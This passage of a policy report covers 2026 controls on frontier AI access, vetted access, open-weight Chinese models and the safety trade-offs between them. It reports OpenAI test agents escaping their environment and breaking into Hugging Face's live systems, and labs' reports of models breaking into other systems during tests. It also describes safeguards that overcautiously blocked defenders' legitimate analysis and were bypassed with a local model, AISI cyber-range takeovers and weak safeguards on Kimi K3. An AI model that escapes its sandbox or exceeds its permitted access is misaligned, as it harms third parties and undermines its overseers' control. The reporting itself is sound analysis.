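The department could defend itself by pointing to what a model produces. If Mythos writes a working attack for a foreign customer, that customer receives something dangerous, even though the weights never leave Anthropic's computers. Mayer Brown saw this as a possible narrow reading of the letter, in which the department was controlling a model's ability to produce attacks, not claiming authority over AI models in general. On a broad reading, many American companies that sell AI services online might need licences for foreign customers, and some might need them for foreign employees who maintain the systems.

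On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes software for lawyers, asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order. Legion is American but employs developers in Canada, who could no longer do their work. It called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential", as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown*. Legion argued that the government had exceeded its powers under the 2018 act, among others, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026).

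Sawicki (2026) reported on 7 July in *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* that Legion dropped the case after the department lifted the controls. The department's theory therefore remains untested, and officials could use it again. A short order is hard to challenge because it may end before a judge can decide whether it was legal.

The closest thing to a ruling came in a different dispute. In September a divided panel of the federal appeals court in Washington found that the Pentagon was justified in citing national security to exclude Claude from its supply chain, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*. The decision suggests that judges may defer to officials who invoke national security, but deciding what the military and its suppliers buy is a much narrower power than controlling who else in the world may use a product.

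### Allies on the wrong side of the line

The June order made no exception for friendly countries. Canada's government had received access to Mythos earlier that month (Rieger, 2026, *US foreign access ban on Anthropic models*). The British government's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before launch, and its staff are foreign nationals too.

Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, called the decision "a massive wake-up call". Cohere competes with Anthropic, so it stood to benefit from the alarm. But some Canadian commentators with no commercial stake drew a similar lesson, arguing that middle powers need to guarantee their access to foreign frontier models.

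The way the government eased the order gave them more reason to worry. The organisations approved on 26 June were American, and on 30 June Anthropic was still working with officials to restore access for other partners at home and abroad. For part of June, American companies could use Mythos to repair their software while foreign members of Project Glasswing waited for permission to resume doing the same.

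### How vetted access works

Under vetted access, a developer checks both who is asking and what they ask for, starting with a list of approved users. Anthropic chose the members itself when it started Project Glasswing in April. From June, the government also had a say, and under the executive order officials are now invited to help select such partners for any covered model.

Users who are not on the list depend on the second check. Anthropic runs smaller AI systems, called classifiers, that monitor each conversation and step in when a request looks like it seeks help with a cyberattack. In Fable 5, Anthropic blocks clearly harmful requests and ambiguous ones that could come from an attacker or a defender. It also blocks some requests that are probably harmless, so that a harmful request has to look very innocent to get through. Anthropic calls this a safety margin and made it much wider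 for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

A wide margin blocks far more harmless requests than harmful ones, because harmful requests are rare. Suppose customers make a million requests and one in a thousand is harmful.

| Safety margin | Harmful requests blocked (of 1,000) | Harmless requests blocked (of 999,000) | Share of blocked requests that were harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow: catches 95%, wrongly blocks 1% | 950 | 9,990 | 91% |
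| Wide: catches 99%, wrongly blocks 3% | 990 | 29,970 | 97% |

With these invented figures, widening the margin stops 40 more harmful requests but also blocks about 20,000 more harmless ones, or about 500 for each additional harmful request stopped. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much damage a single harmful request can do.

The safeguards mostly burden people whose honest work resembles an attack. Anthropic acknowledged that the filter it added in June would wrongly block more requests during routine programming and debugging. An older model, Opus 4.8, answered those requests instead. Anthropic also began keeping Fable customers' data for 30 days to investigate misuse, which it admitted hurt it with customers.

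Checking nationality would add another burden. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised companies to consider whether they needed controls to establish AI users' nationality. An AI company that had such controls in June could have kept serving Americans, but it would have had to ask hundreds of millions of people for proof of citizenship, and Canadian developers at a company like Legion would still have lost access.

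Neither check is perfect. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to build safeguards that nobody can get around, and it aims to make serious breaches hard to carry out and to detect them quickly. The dispute in June was therefore partly about how serious a breach has to be before a government should act, and nobody had agreed on a scale for measuring severity.

Anthropic has since begun working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to draft a system for scoring breaches. The score would depend on how much a breach lets a user do beyond what existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort an attack would still need, and how easily others could find the technique. According to Anthropic, Amazon's finding would score low on the first criterion because weaker models could do the same. A government might well weigh the criteria differently, especially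 if the companies that wrote them also do the scoring.

### A review process that outsiders cannot read

The White House announced on 3 August that it had finished the voluntary review framework Trump ordered in June. It did not publish the document, the tests or a starting date, Sherri Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*. It had still not released the framework by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

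Large companies have seen the unpublished review framework. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that open-source developers had largely missed out on the preview, and that a coalition of left- and right-wing groups wanted the White House to publish the document. Smaller companies that don't know the rules can't plan their launches around them, because they have to guess whether their next model will need a review.

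Officials have good reasons to keep some of the review process secret. A public list of the hacking tests would show adversaries what the NSA considers dangerous, and developers could train their models to do badly on the tests. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) accepts this and agrees that some security review before release is reasonable. But she points out that export rules have long combined secret methods with public thresholds, such as the length of an encryption key or the speed of a processor. A company could look up whether a rule applied to its product without learning how the government had chosen the threshold.

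De Mooy wants the government to publish which abilities trigger a review and the criteria for choosing who gets early access. She also proposes a right to a written explanation and an appeal, and a fixed time limit after which the developer could release its model unless officials named a legal power to stop it. The executive order includes none of these. Its 30-day limit comes closest, but the government has not explained when the 30 days start or what happens when they run out.

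A simple public threshold would be hard to choose. Earlier federal rules and California's vetoed SB 1047 set the threshold at 10^26 arithmetic operations of training compute, and the European Union sets it at 10^25. By Epoch AI's estimates, GPT-5 would have fallen below the American threshold and Kimi K2 Thinking below both. De Mooy therefore sees compute as a first screen, so that developers know to expect a closer look, followed by tests of dangerous abilities.

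The public may also learn less about test results. De Mooy cites reports that, days after Trump signed the order, the administration told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments. CAISI did publish an assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2 in July, so the instruction either had exceptions or did not last.

### The September accord

On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's AI company signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, each company agreed to monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team confirm that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor, and give an independent board committee oversight of the whole system. The controls are meant to cover biological, chemical and hacking risks, and to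 stop models from breaking into other systems. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had all recently reported such break-ins during tests.

The accord creates no legal duties, though its signatories accept that it may "make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time (IANS, *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord*). Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies had to police themselves. He described the stakes as a race, saying "Whoever wins super intelligence wins."

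A few days later, Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. Its other leaders include the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection and competition law.

On 3 December, after meeting with the companies, the White House announced deadlines. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the companies are to form their internal teams and hire auditors by 31 December, and have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. Their board committees will "aim" to meet by the January date. If the companies keep to this, outsiders will be checking the controls of every major American developer for the first time, though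 the companies will choose and pay the auditors.

The accord covers how companies build and monitor their models, but not who may use them. Access still depends on each developer's list of approved users and on the unpublished review framework. The Commerce Department can send another letter to a company that refuses to cooperate.

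## Do open weights put advanced AI in everyone's hands?

The Commerce Department's letter in June took Fable 5 away from everyone because Anthropic ran every copy. The department could not have done that to an open-weight model, because everyone who downloads the weights has a complete copy. Chinese developers publish most of the strongest open-weight models, and American officials have repeatedly considered discouraging or stopping American companies from using them. People who download a model can keep using it without its developer, but running the largest models takes hardware worth hundreds of thousands of dollars, and no developer has to publish its next model.

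### What a copy of Kimi K3 is good for

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and posted the weights on 27 July. With 2.8 trillion parameters, it was the largest open-weight model at the time, according to Caixin's *Kimi K3 Demand Surge Forces Moonshot AI to Pause Sign-Ups* (2026). It trailed the best American models by some months overall but matched or beat them on several tests.

An organisation that runs K3 on its own computers can keep using it if Moonshot goes bankrupt, raises its prices or comes into conflict with the US government. If Legion LegalTech's Canadian developers had been using a downloaded model in June, the order against Anthropic would not have stopped their work.

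Owners can also change the model. Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, built its Composer 2 model on a version of Kimi, according to NDTV's *Trump Administration Weighs Forcing US Firms To Disclose Chinese AI use*. This saved the company most of the cost of training a large model from scratch.

People who never download K3 may still benefit, because several companies can host the same model and compete on price. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) lists launch prices of $3 per million input tokens, $0.30 per million input tokens the model has already processed, and $15 per million output tokens. If nine-tenths of the input has already been processed, the long programming job that costs about $10 on Claude Fable 5.2 would cost about $4 on K3, though K3 might need more attempts to finish it.

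Moonshot has limited this competition, however. Willison (2026) writes in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* that the licence for Kimi K2, released in July 2025, required only that very large businesses display the model's name. K3's licence, on Moonshot AI's download page, *Kimi-K3*, requires a business that sells access to models to reach a separate agreement with Moonshot if it and its affiliates take in more than $20 million in any 12 months. Smaller hosts and organisations that use K3 only internally don't need an agreement. Most hosts with enough chips to undercut Moonshot on a large scale therefore need its permission.

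### What it costs to run

At 4 bits each, 2.8 trillion parameters take up 1.4 terabytes. The actual download is 1.56 terabytes, partly because the number format stores extra scaling information alongside the weights. Eight AI chips with 192 gigabytes of memory each can hold 1.536 terabytes, which is enough for the 1.4 terabytes but not for the actual file. The chips also need memory for the text the model is working on.

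K3 needs so much memory because of its mixture-of-experts design. It uses only 16 of its 896 experts for each token, which keeps computation modest. But the next token may need a different 16, so the computer has to keep all 896 in fast memory.

vLLM's *Kimi K3*, a guide to running the model with a popular free program, recommends a machine with at least eight of Nvidia's or AMD's newer chips, each with 288 gigabytes of memory, and several such machines for real traffic. Moonshot, the model's developer, recommends 64 or more chips because the model runs more efficiently when the work is spread over a large, fast network.

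On 28 July, the cloud company Hyperstack got K3 running on 32 of Nvidia's older H100 chips, at a total of $64 an hour. Nvidia doesn't publish prices for its newest chips, so the purchase costs in the table assume $60,000 per chip, including its share of the server, and leave out electricity and staff.

| Way of using K3 | Approximate cost |
|---|---|
| Moonshot's hosted service | $4 for one long programming job |
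| Renting 32 H100 chips | $1,536 a day, or $560,000 a year |
| Buying 8 of the newest chips | $480,000 |
| Buying 64 of the newest chips | $3.8 million |

Renting the chips for a day costs as much as about 370 programming jobs on Moonshot's service. A bank with hundreds of programmers might have that much work, and might pay extra anyway to keep its code private. Few other users would do either. The Standard's *Moonshot AI releases full model weights of its Kimi K3*, citing Reuters, reported that most users were unlikely to run the model themselves because of the cost.

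Even buyers with enough money may not be able to get the chips. Since 19 November, the US government has required licences to ship H100s and other advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, with exceptions for qualifying American companies, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. A hospital in Jakarta can download K3 for free but may have to wait for US approval to buy the chips to run it.

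Smaller models are much easier to run. A laptop with 32 gigabytes of memory can hold a model of perhaps 50 billion parameters, about a fiftieth the size of K3. Developers are also getting more out of each parameter. In late November Z.AI released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters, and claimed that a new design lets it match models with two to three trillion. At 4 bits each, its weights would take about 375 gigabytes, a quarter as much as K3's. If Z.AI is right and publishes the weights, as it did for GLM-5.3, the hardware for running a model of K3's class would become several times cheaper within months. But frontier companies can use the same methods to improve their largest models, so cheaper hardware would not necessarily narrow the gap between rich and poor users.

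### Moonshot runs out of chips

Moonshot could not serve everyone who wanted K3 either. TechNode (2026) reported that requests had pushed its computers close to their limit within 48 hours of the launch. On 19 July the company stopped accepting new consumer subscriptions so that existing subscribers would not lose service. Semafor's *Demand for Chinese AI strains compute* (2026) treated the pause as a sign that Chinese companies struggle to serve customers around the world.

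For the next eight days, new customers could neither subscribe nor download the weights, though Moonshot also sold developers access through its API. Once Moonshot posted the weights, other companies could run K3 on chips that Moonshot did not have. This is the clearest way open weights widen access. They don't add computing power, but they let people who already have some use it to run the model.

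### What Moonshot kept

Someone with a model's weights can adapt it but cannot rebuild it without the original training data and methods. NVIDIA, which also offers Moonshot's K3, lists the amount of training data and the methods used to collect and label it as undisclosed. In Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, Stanford computer scientist James Landay distinguished open-weight models from open-source ones, whose developers also release enough information and code for outsiders to study how the models work.

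Landay warned that users might not know what was in the model or whether it could send their data elsewhere. Weights are only numbers and cannot send data on their own, but the software around them can. The sample instructions for loading K3 set the user's computer to trust code that comes with the model, though anyone can read that code before running it. Hidden behaviour that a developer has trained into the weights is much harder to find, because nobody can yet tell from trillions of numbers what a model has been trained to do.

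Moonshot is also not obliged to give people who downloaded K3 a successor. Someone who downloaded it in July still has the same model, but several newer ones have since surpassed it.

The next version, Kimi K4, could be delayed until around the middle of 2027, a person familiar with Moonshot's operations told Reuters, according to The Business Times. Moonshot had been releasing a major model every six months, but it trains them mostly on rented chips abroad. The November rule also requires data centres outside the United States to get a licence before providing Chinese companies with more computing power than about 750 H100s. Moonshot expects that losing all its overseas computing power could stretch the interval between releases to a year or more.

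Z.AI missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, partly because American companies had become better at blocking distillation. Kyle Chan of Brookings told VOA (*US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models*, 2026) that blocking distillation would first delay the smaller updates between major releases, while the limits on rented chips would do more to delay the major releases. Data centres that were already serving Chinese customers have until 17 February 2027 to get permission to continue, so the full effect of these limits will not be visible until next year.

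### Who uses Chinese open models

American developers use Chinese models heavily. On OpenRouter, a marketplace where programmers can switch between models from many companies, the three most popular models in October 2026 were all Chinese, by number of tokens processed. This ranking overstates their share of the whole market. OpenRouter users tend to shop around for low prices, while large companies often buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic. Counting tokens also gives far more weight to an AI agent that rereads its files thousands of times than to a person asking a question.

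Some large American companies use them too. Airbnb's customer service agent runs on Alibaba's Qwen, and a co-founder of the delivery company DoorDash said it sends some internal tasks to Kimi. Reuters reported in September that even a federal website for searching proposed regulations used an Alibaba model, although the FBI had accused the company of copying Anthropic's technology. Two House committee chairmen have written to Airbnb, Anysphere and DoorDash as part of an investigation.

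Ordinary consumers in most rich countries use open-weight models much less. DeepSeek received 4.0 percent of traffic to AI platforms in June 2026, down from 5.3 percent a year earlier, according to Similarweb figures reported by PPC Land. But in its adoption report for the second half of 2025, Microsoft estimated that DeepSeek use in Africa was two to four times as high as in other regions. It also found strong use in Russia, Iran, Cuba and Belarus, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not serve.

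Most of these people probably use DeepSeek's free app, so they have hosted access, not the weights. The Chinese models reach people the American companies leave out, but businesses such as Anysphere and the cloud companies get the independence that comes from holding the weights.

### The attempts to restrict Chinese models

Trump administration officials began looking for ways to discourage the use of Chinese models well before K3. In 2025 the Commerce Department considered adding several Chinese AI companies to its Entity List, which already included two Chinese chip developers, according to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026). The list restricts exports to a company, not downloads from it, but a source told Axios that a listing would effectively cut off American access. Officials who worried about stifling innovation blocked this and three other plans.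 Some of those officials, including Sriram Krishnan, later left the government.

K3 revived the idea, and in July the White House chief of staff, the Treasury secretary and the commerce secretary debated sanctions, a trade blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with Chinese developers of open models, according to a *New York Times* report summarised in The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*. The *Times* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had pushed for restrictions on their Chinese rivals on national security grounds. Dario Amodei denied that Anthropic had ever sought a ban on open-weight models. David Sacks, by then an outside adviser, accused the leading closed developers of wanting the government to eliminate their open-source competition.

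Supporters of restrictions fear that cheap Chinese models will make American companies dependent on China. A company depends less on China with open weights than with a hosted service, because it can keep its copy if relations break down, but it would still need another source of upgrades. According to Axios, powerful American alternatives were "limited at best" in July.

A ban would also be hard to enforce because anyone can download the weights and run them privately, as Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* pointed out. Companies like Airbnb would obey it to avoid legal trouble and protect their reputations, but criminals would not. The ban would therefore be most effective against the users who worry security officials least, though it could still reduce the influence Chinese developers gain from having American customers.

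### The letter of 24 July

On 24 July, 25 companies and groups published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, urging the government not to crack down on open models (The Next Web, *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights*). The signatories included Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, and Jensen Huang promoted the letter in his first post on X. The letter had 77 signatories by 27 July, according to PPC Land, and more than 270 on 3 August, according to Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026).

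The signatories argue that open weights let universities and start-ups build on advanced models without training their own or paying frontier prices for every task. Customers can control their data and switch suppliers, and competition among model developers, cloud companies and chipmakers lowers prices. The signatories concede that developers cannot control weights after releasing them and that modified copies are hard to trace. They ask the government to give start-ups and researchers more access to compute, fund shared datasets and testing tools, and avoid premature restrictions.

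The letter never mentions China, although a possible ban on Chinese models prompted it. This let the signatories defend open weights as an American cause when most of the leading examples were Chinese. It also put them in an awkward position, because that month in Shanghai Xi Jinping called for "open source, collaboration and sharing". Fortune (2026) noted that Xi and Huang were now making similar appeals from rival capitals.

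Many signatories would lose business under a ban. Nvidia sells the chips that run open models, while Together AI and Fireworks AI sell access to them. DoorDash also signed, as did SpaceX, which has since bought Anysphere. But the signatories are right that open weights spread access and weaken the largest developers' control over customers. Amodei accepted much of this but disputed their claim that openness makes AI safer.

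OpenAI and Google did not sign at first but added their names over the following weekend, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. Days earlier, Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, had written on X that a world dominated by open-weight models could bring "full AI communism". Signing committed neither company to much, because both publish the weights of some models and keep their best ones closed.

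### What the government has decided

| Date | Proposal or decision | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Put Chinese AI companies on the Entity List, warn companies against their models, make American hosts liable for breaches, or use supply-chain rules | Officials dropped all four |
| June 2026 | A panel of several agencies approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List | The administration held off |
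| July 2026 | Sanctions, a blacklist or a cloud ban | Officials backed away |
| August 2026 | Review framework for frontier models | Leaves released open models alone |
| November 2026 | Make companies disclose their use of Chinese models | Under discussion |
| November 2026 | License large-scale rentals of advanced chips to Chinese companies abroad | In force |

In June, the administration held off blacklisting DeepSeek and other Chinese firms to avoid friction with Beijing, according to Stan (2026), in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*. In August, Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reported that the administration's unpublished review framework explicitly left open models unrestricted once their developers had released them. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026) reported that by mid-October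 officials had still not put any Chinese open-weight developer on the Entity List over distillation. It described narrower measures, including bans on government purchases, that were taking the place of a general ban.

Reuters reported on 18 November that the Treasury and the White House science office had discussed making companies such as Airbnb post a notice on their websites if they used Chinese models. It was unclear whether the idea had much support. *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models*, published in Just Security, proposes testing every model for dangerous abilities, whatever its origin, and allowing only those that pass onto the American market.

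American companies can therefore still use K3 legally. The government's strongest action targets the computing power that Moonshot needs for K4. If it succeeds, it will affect everyone who relies on Chinese open models, including people in countries that American companies don't serve.

### Why Chinese companies publish weights, and why they might stop

Chan argues that publishing the weights makes up for a shortage of chips. Moonshot cannot serve all its potential customers, but American and European cloud companies can run K3 on hardware they have already paid for. K3 becomes widely used, while Moonshot still earns money from subscriptions and its API and can charge larger hosts under the K3 licence. Publishing also helps overcome distrust, because a foreign company can use a Chinese model without sending its data to China. Xi's support for openness gives Chinese companies a political reason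 to publish.

Most of these reasons would weaken if Chinese companies caught up. A company with the best model and enough chips to run it would earn more by keeping the weights private and selling access, as OpenAI and Anthropic do. Alibaba has already withheld the weights of Qwen3-Max, its largest model of 2025. Semafor reports that Moonshot is preparing to list its shares in Hong Kong, and shareholders may ask why it gives away its most valuable product. Beijing could also change its mind about open weights, although its draft export rules exempt technology that developers have already published.

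The American chip rule could delay the next open models by making training harder. But it also leaves Chinese companies with fewer chips to serve customers, so they have more reason to publish the models they finish. If the shortage eased, they could train new models sooner but would have less need to share them. Moonshot's licence gives everyone lasting rights to K3 but does not cover K4.

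## Is it safer to spread advanced AI widely or keep it with a few?

The answer depends on what the AI can do. Wide access is probably safer for most abilities, because ordinary users gain a lot from them and criminals gain little. The answer is less clear for hacking, and there is a good case for letting defenders use a new ability some months before everyone else. The case for restriction is strongest for abilities that could help someone start a pandemic.

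Spreading advanced AI widely could put it in the hands of people who would misuse it, while restricting it could give a few companies and governments power that nobody else can check. Reducing one danger often increases the other. A developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer stop a criminal from using it. A government that limits a model to a hundred approved organisations gives them an advantage over everyone else and lets officials choose who has it.

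### The break-in at Hugging Face

An incident in July 2026 showed how hard it is to avoid both dangers. AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their intended environment and broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models for people to download. In *The Defender's Window*, Greg Brockman wrote that the agents had combined previously unknown software flaws with login details leaked online. He admitted that OpenAI had underestimated its models' hacking ability. OpenAI itself was running the agents, so keeping them from the public did not protect Hugging Face.

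Hugging Face's engineers first tried to analyse the attack with leading hosted models, which meant submitting large amounts of the attackers' code. The models' safeguards could not tell an investigator from an attacker, so they blocked the requests, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The engineers then ran Z.AI's open-weight model GLM-5.2 on their own computers and finished the analysis in hours, when it would usually take days.

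This is good evidence that restrictions can hurt defenders, but few victims have the hardware and staff to run such a model in an emergency. Vetted access might also have worked if Hugging Face had arranged it beforehand. Brockman now advises companies to get their security teams approved for OpenAI's defensive model before they need it.

### Four proposals from the summer of 2026

Mark Zuckerberg made the fullest case for wide access in Meta's 10 August essay *The Future is for Everyone*. He argues that people with competing interests keep one another in check, and that no single superintelligence could be good to everyone because people want incompatible things. He says that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person could win cases they deserved to lose, but if everyone had one, courts would be fairer than they are now. He makes the same argument about hacking, saying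 that if everyone had a superintelligent security expert, people would use them to repair every system.

Under his plan, Meta would offer free versions to billions of people and sell extra computing power by auction. Developers would give the government early versions of models still in training, so it could repair critical systems without delaying the public release. Meta's independent directors would approve the safety criteria for its models and check each release against them.

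The auction weakens the comparison with lawyers because a large company could buy its lawyer much more computing power than a tenant could, so the richer side might keep its advantage. Zuckerberg also wants the police and armed forces to have more compute than criminals, and in some cases better models, so safety in his plan depends partly on unequal access. Chan and Ortutay (2026) reported in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* that Matt Lane of the digital rights group Fight for the Future agreed with him about open-source AI but objected that only Meta would benefit if everyone used Meta's systems.

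Dario Amodei is more worried about misuse. His July post for Anthropic called for chip controls, action against distillation and mandatory safety tests. He described open-weight models without dangerous abilities as a public good, but rejected the claim in the industry's open letter of 24 July that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He wrote that the opposite seemed at least as likely and that tests before release should settle the question.

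In June he had proposed outside tests for hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. Under the proposal, a government agency could block or withdraw a model that failed, The Decoder reported. The agency could withdraw a hosted model at any time, but it would have to stop an open-weight model before the developer published it. It could not stop a model published in Beijing unless China adopted the same tests.

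*A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, by Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis, proposes an arrangement with less government involvement. It would create a standards body modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which the American securities industry pays for and the federal government oversees. The body would set the benchmark scores that define a frontier model. At first, developers would voluntarily submit frontier models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, these models would have to pass them before being deployed in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers.

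Critics fear that large companies would write rules that only they could afford to follow, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Hassabis would exempt models below the frontier and give open-source developers seats on the board. The exemption would protect a university or a small start-up, but not a new company whose first excellent model crosses the threshold.

Sam Altman has tried to take a middle course. In April, he wrote in *Our principles* (Altman 2026) that power should be decentralised, but that OpenAI might at times have to trade "some empowerment for more resilience". In June, he and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, promised everyone on Earth a "personal AGI" in *Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki 2026). They also wanted an international organisation that could help the world slow frontier development when necessary.

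In July, Altman proposed that the United States lead a forum to set standards and make AI available to countries and companies that "participate and follow the rules", according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026). Conditional access would give governments a reason to join, but people in a country whose government refused would lose access because of a decision they might have opposed.

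| Proposal | Who could use a frontier model | Who could stop its release |
|---|---|---|
| Zuckerberg | Everyone, with extra compute for sale | Meta's board, for Meta's models |
| Amodei | The developer's customers, after mandatory tests | A government agency |
| Hassabis | The developer's customers, after a review | The standards body, once reviews become mandatory |
| Altman | Countries and companies that follow the forum's rules | No outside evaluator, under OpenAI's June plan for federal law |

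The last column shows the sharpest disagreement. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* notes that Anthropic's plan would let the government block or reverse a release, while the evaluator in OpenAI's plan could not. OpenAI later moved closer to Anthropic's position. In September, Lehane's *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026) called for mandatory national safety rules that apply only to the few companies at the frontier, and warned against turning them into a policy against open weights.

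All four men run companies that their proposals would help or at least not hurt. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, accused OpenAI of trying to weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory outside audits, including one in Massachusetts, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. Lehane wrote the same week that OpenAI supported independent audits in the Massachusetts legislation. Both could be true if the company changed its position or the bill changed.

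### Who gains more from AI that can hack?

Defenders have some advantages. They own the source code and can test it before release, and one patch to a widely used program can protect all its users. But an attacker needs only one unpatched flaw, and many organisations install patches late or never.

Early results from Project Glasswing favoured the defenders. By late May, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious software flaws, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla found and repaired 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found with an older Claude model two versions earlier.

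Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*, a Romanian report on AI hacking tests, describes a study that tried to measure the effect of early access. The study compared 13 large American firms in Glasswing with 267 Chinese technology firms, which Anthropic bars from access. The 13 disclosed about 36 more flaws per firm each month, on a base of 29. The gain shrank to about 40 percent when the study compared them with 26 large firms outside China. The smaller estimate is more believable because those firms are more like the 13. But Anthropic chose the 13, and a company that discloses a flaw hasn't necessarily repaired it everywhere.

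Defenders don't always need the most restricted model. Anthropic's business customers used Opus 4.7, an ordinary commercial model, to repair more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Brockman asked ChatGPT to check his personal website, and it found 13 problems in about 15 minutes and fixed them over the next hour. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) disputed the common belief that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws.

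Mythos has a clear lead in turning flaws into working attacks. It scored 57.2 on ExploitBench, a test of that skill, compared with 40.7 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. If this is its main advantage, restricting Mythos hinders attackers more than defenders. But defenders need some of that skill too, because the surest way to show that a flaw is dangerous is to exploit it.

Most of the difficulty now is in fixing flaws. By late May Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the maintainers of open-source programs, who had patched 75. Many of these maintainers are volunteers, and some asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly. Patrick Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, checked Anthropic's public records almost five months after the programme began. The main ledger marked 202 of 26,153 findings as fixed, but Anthropic's dashboard showed 421.

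Garrity's company sells information about software flaws, but he worked from Anthropic's data. He also found that Claude had rated 91.5 percent of findings as serious, while the maintainers rated 51.3 percent of the same findings as serious. The backlog is therefore less alarming than its size suggests. But volunteers have to read the minor and mistaken reports too, and the serious flaws stay open while they do.

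AI has also become much better at cyberattacks. In December the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that two OpenAI models had taken over Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong protections and no planted route for an attacker. Both succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, typically needed 42.6 hours and $429. Its November successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, needed 15.4 hours and $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

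AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. The network had no human defenders, and a faulty router setting gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The test still suggests that a few hundred dollars may now be enough to defeat protections that used to take a skilled attacker's time, but it doesn't show that AI can beat a competent security team.

Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) describes reports that suspected Chinese hackers had used autonomous AI against several government organisations in an Asian country by mid-August. Booz Allen sells cyber defence services, so it benefits when people worry about such attacks, but Anthropic had already disclosed a similar campaign in 2025.

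*Tipping the Scales*, a 2025 study from the Center for a New American Security, concludes that neither attackers nor defenders have a predetermined advantage, and that decisions about developing and deploying AI can change the balance. Evidence from 2026 supports this. A company with its own code and a paid security team can gain more from wide access than it loses. A hospital that relies on old software and has no such team is more exposed, because attackers can use AI right away while its repairs may take a year.

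### What a few months' head start is worth

Withholding a model gives defenders time to prepare before others match it. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes the lag between closed and open models, recently four to seven months in hacking ability, as time to prepare. Once open models catch up, anyone can run a similar model without safeguards. UK AISI and the US CAISI reported that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it when their testers asked it to build attacks.

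Other tests suggest similar or shorter head starts for closed models. At the end of 2025, no publicly evaluated model could solve anything on CyScenarioBench, a test of long hacking operations. Closed models began to succeed in early 2026, and K3 did so in July, according to Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. In a November test by the evaluation company Vals, an open-weight DeepSeek model completed 73 percent of the objectives, compared with 81 percent for an OpenAI model available only to approved users. An attempt cost $2 to $3 with DeepSeek and $17 to $46 with OpenAI's model.

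The follower may therefore be nearly as good and cheaper. If the usual lag applied to GPT-6 Astra's attack on Zero Energy, people could first download a model capable of it between January and April 2027. AISI warns that open models may not match the most recent jumps in capability as quickly.

Whether defenders' head start is long enough depends on how fast they repair flaws. If they repair half of the remaining flaws every *h* months, the share still open after a head start of *L* months is 2^(−*L*/*h*).

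| Time to repair half the flaws | Still open after 4 months | Still open after 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 6% | 1% |
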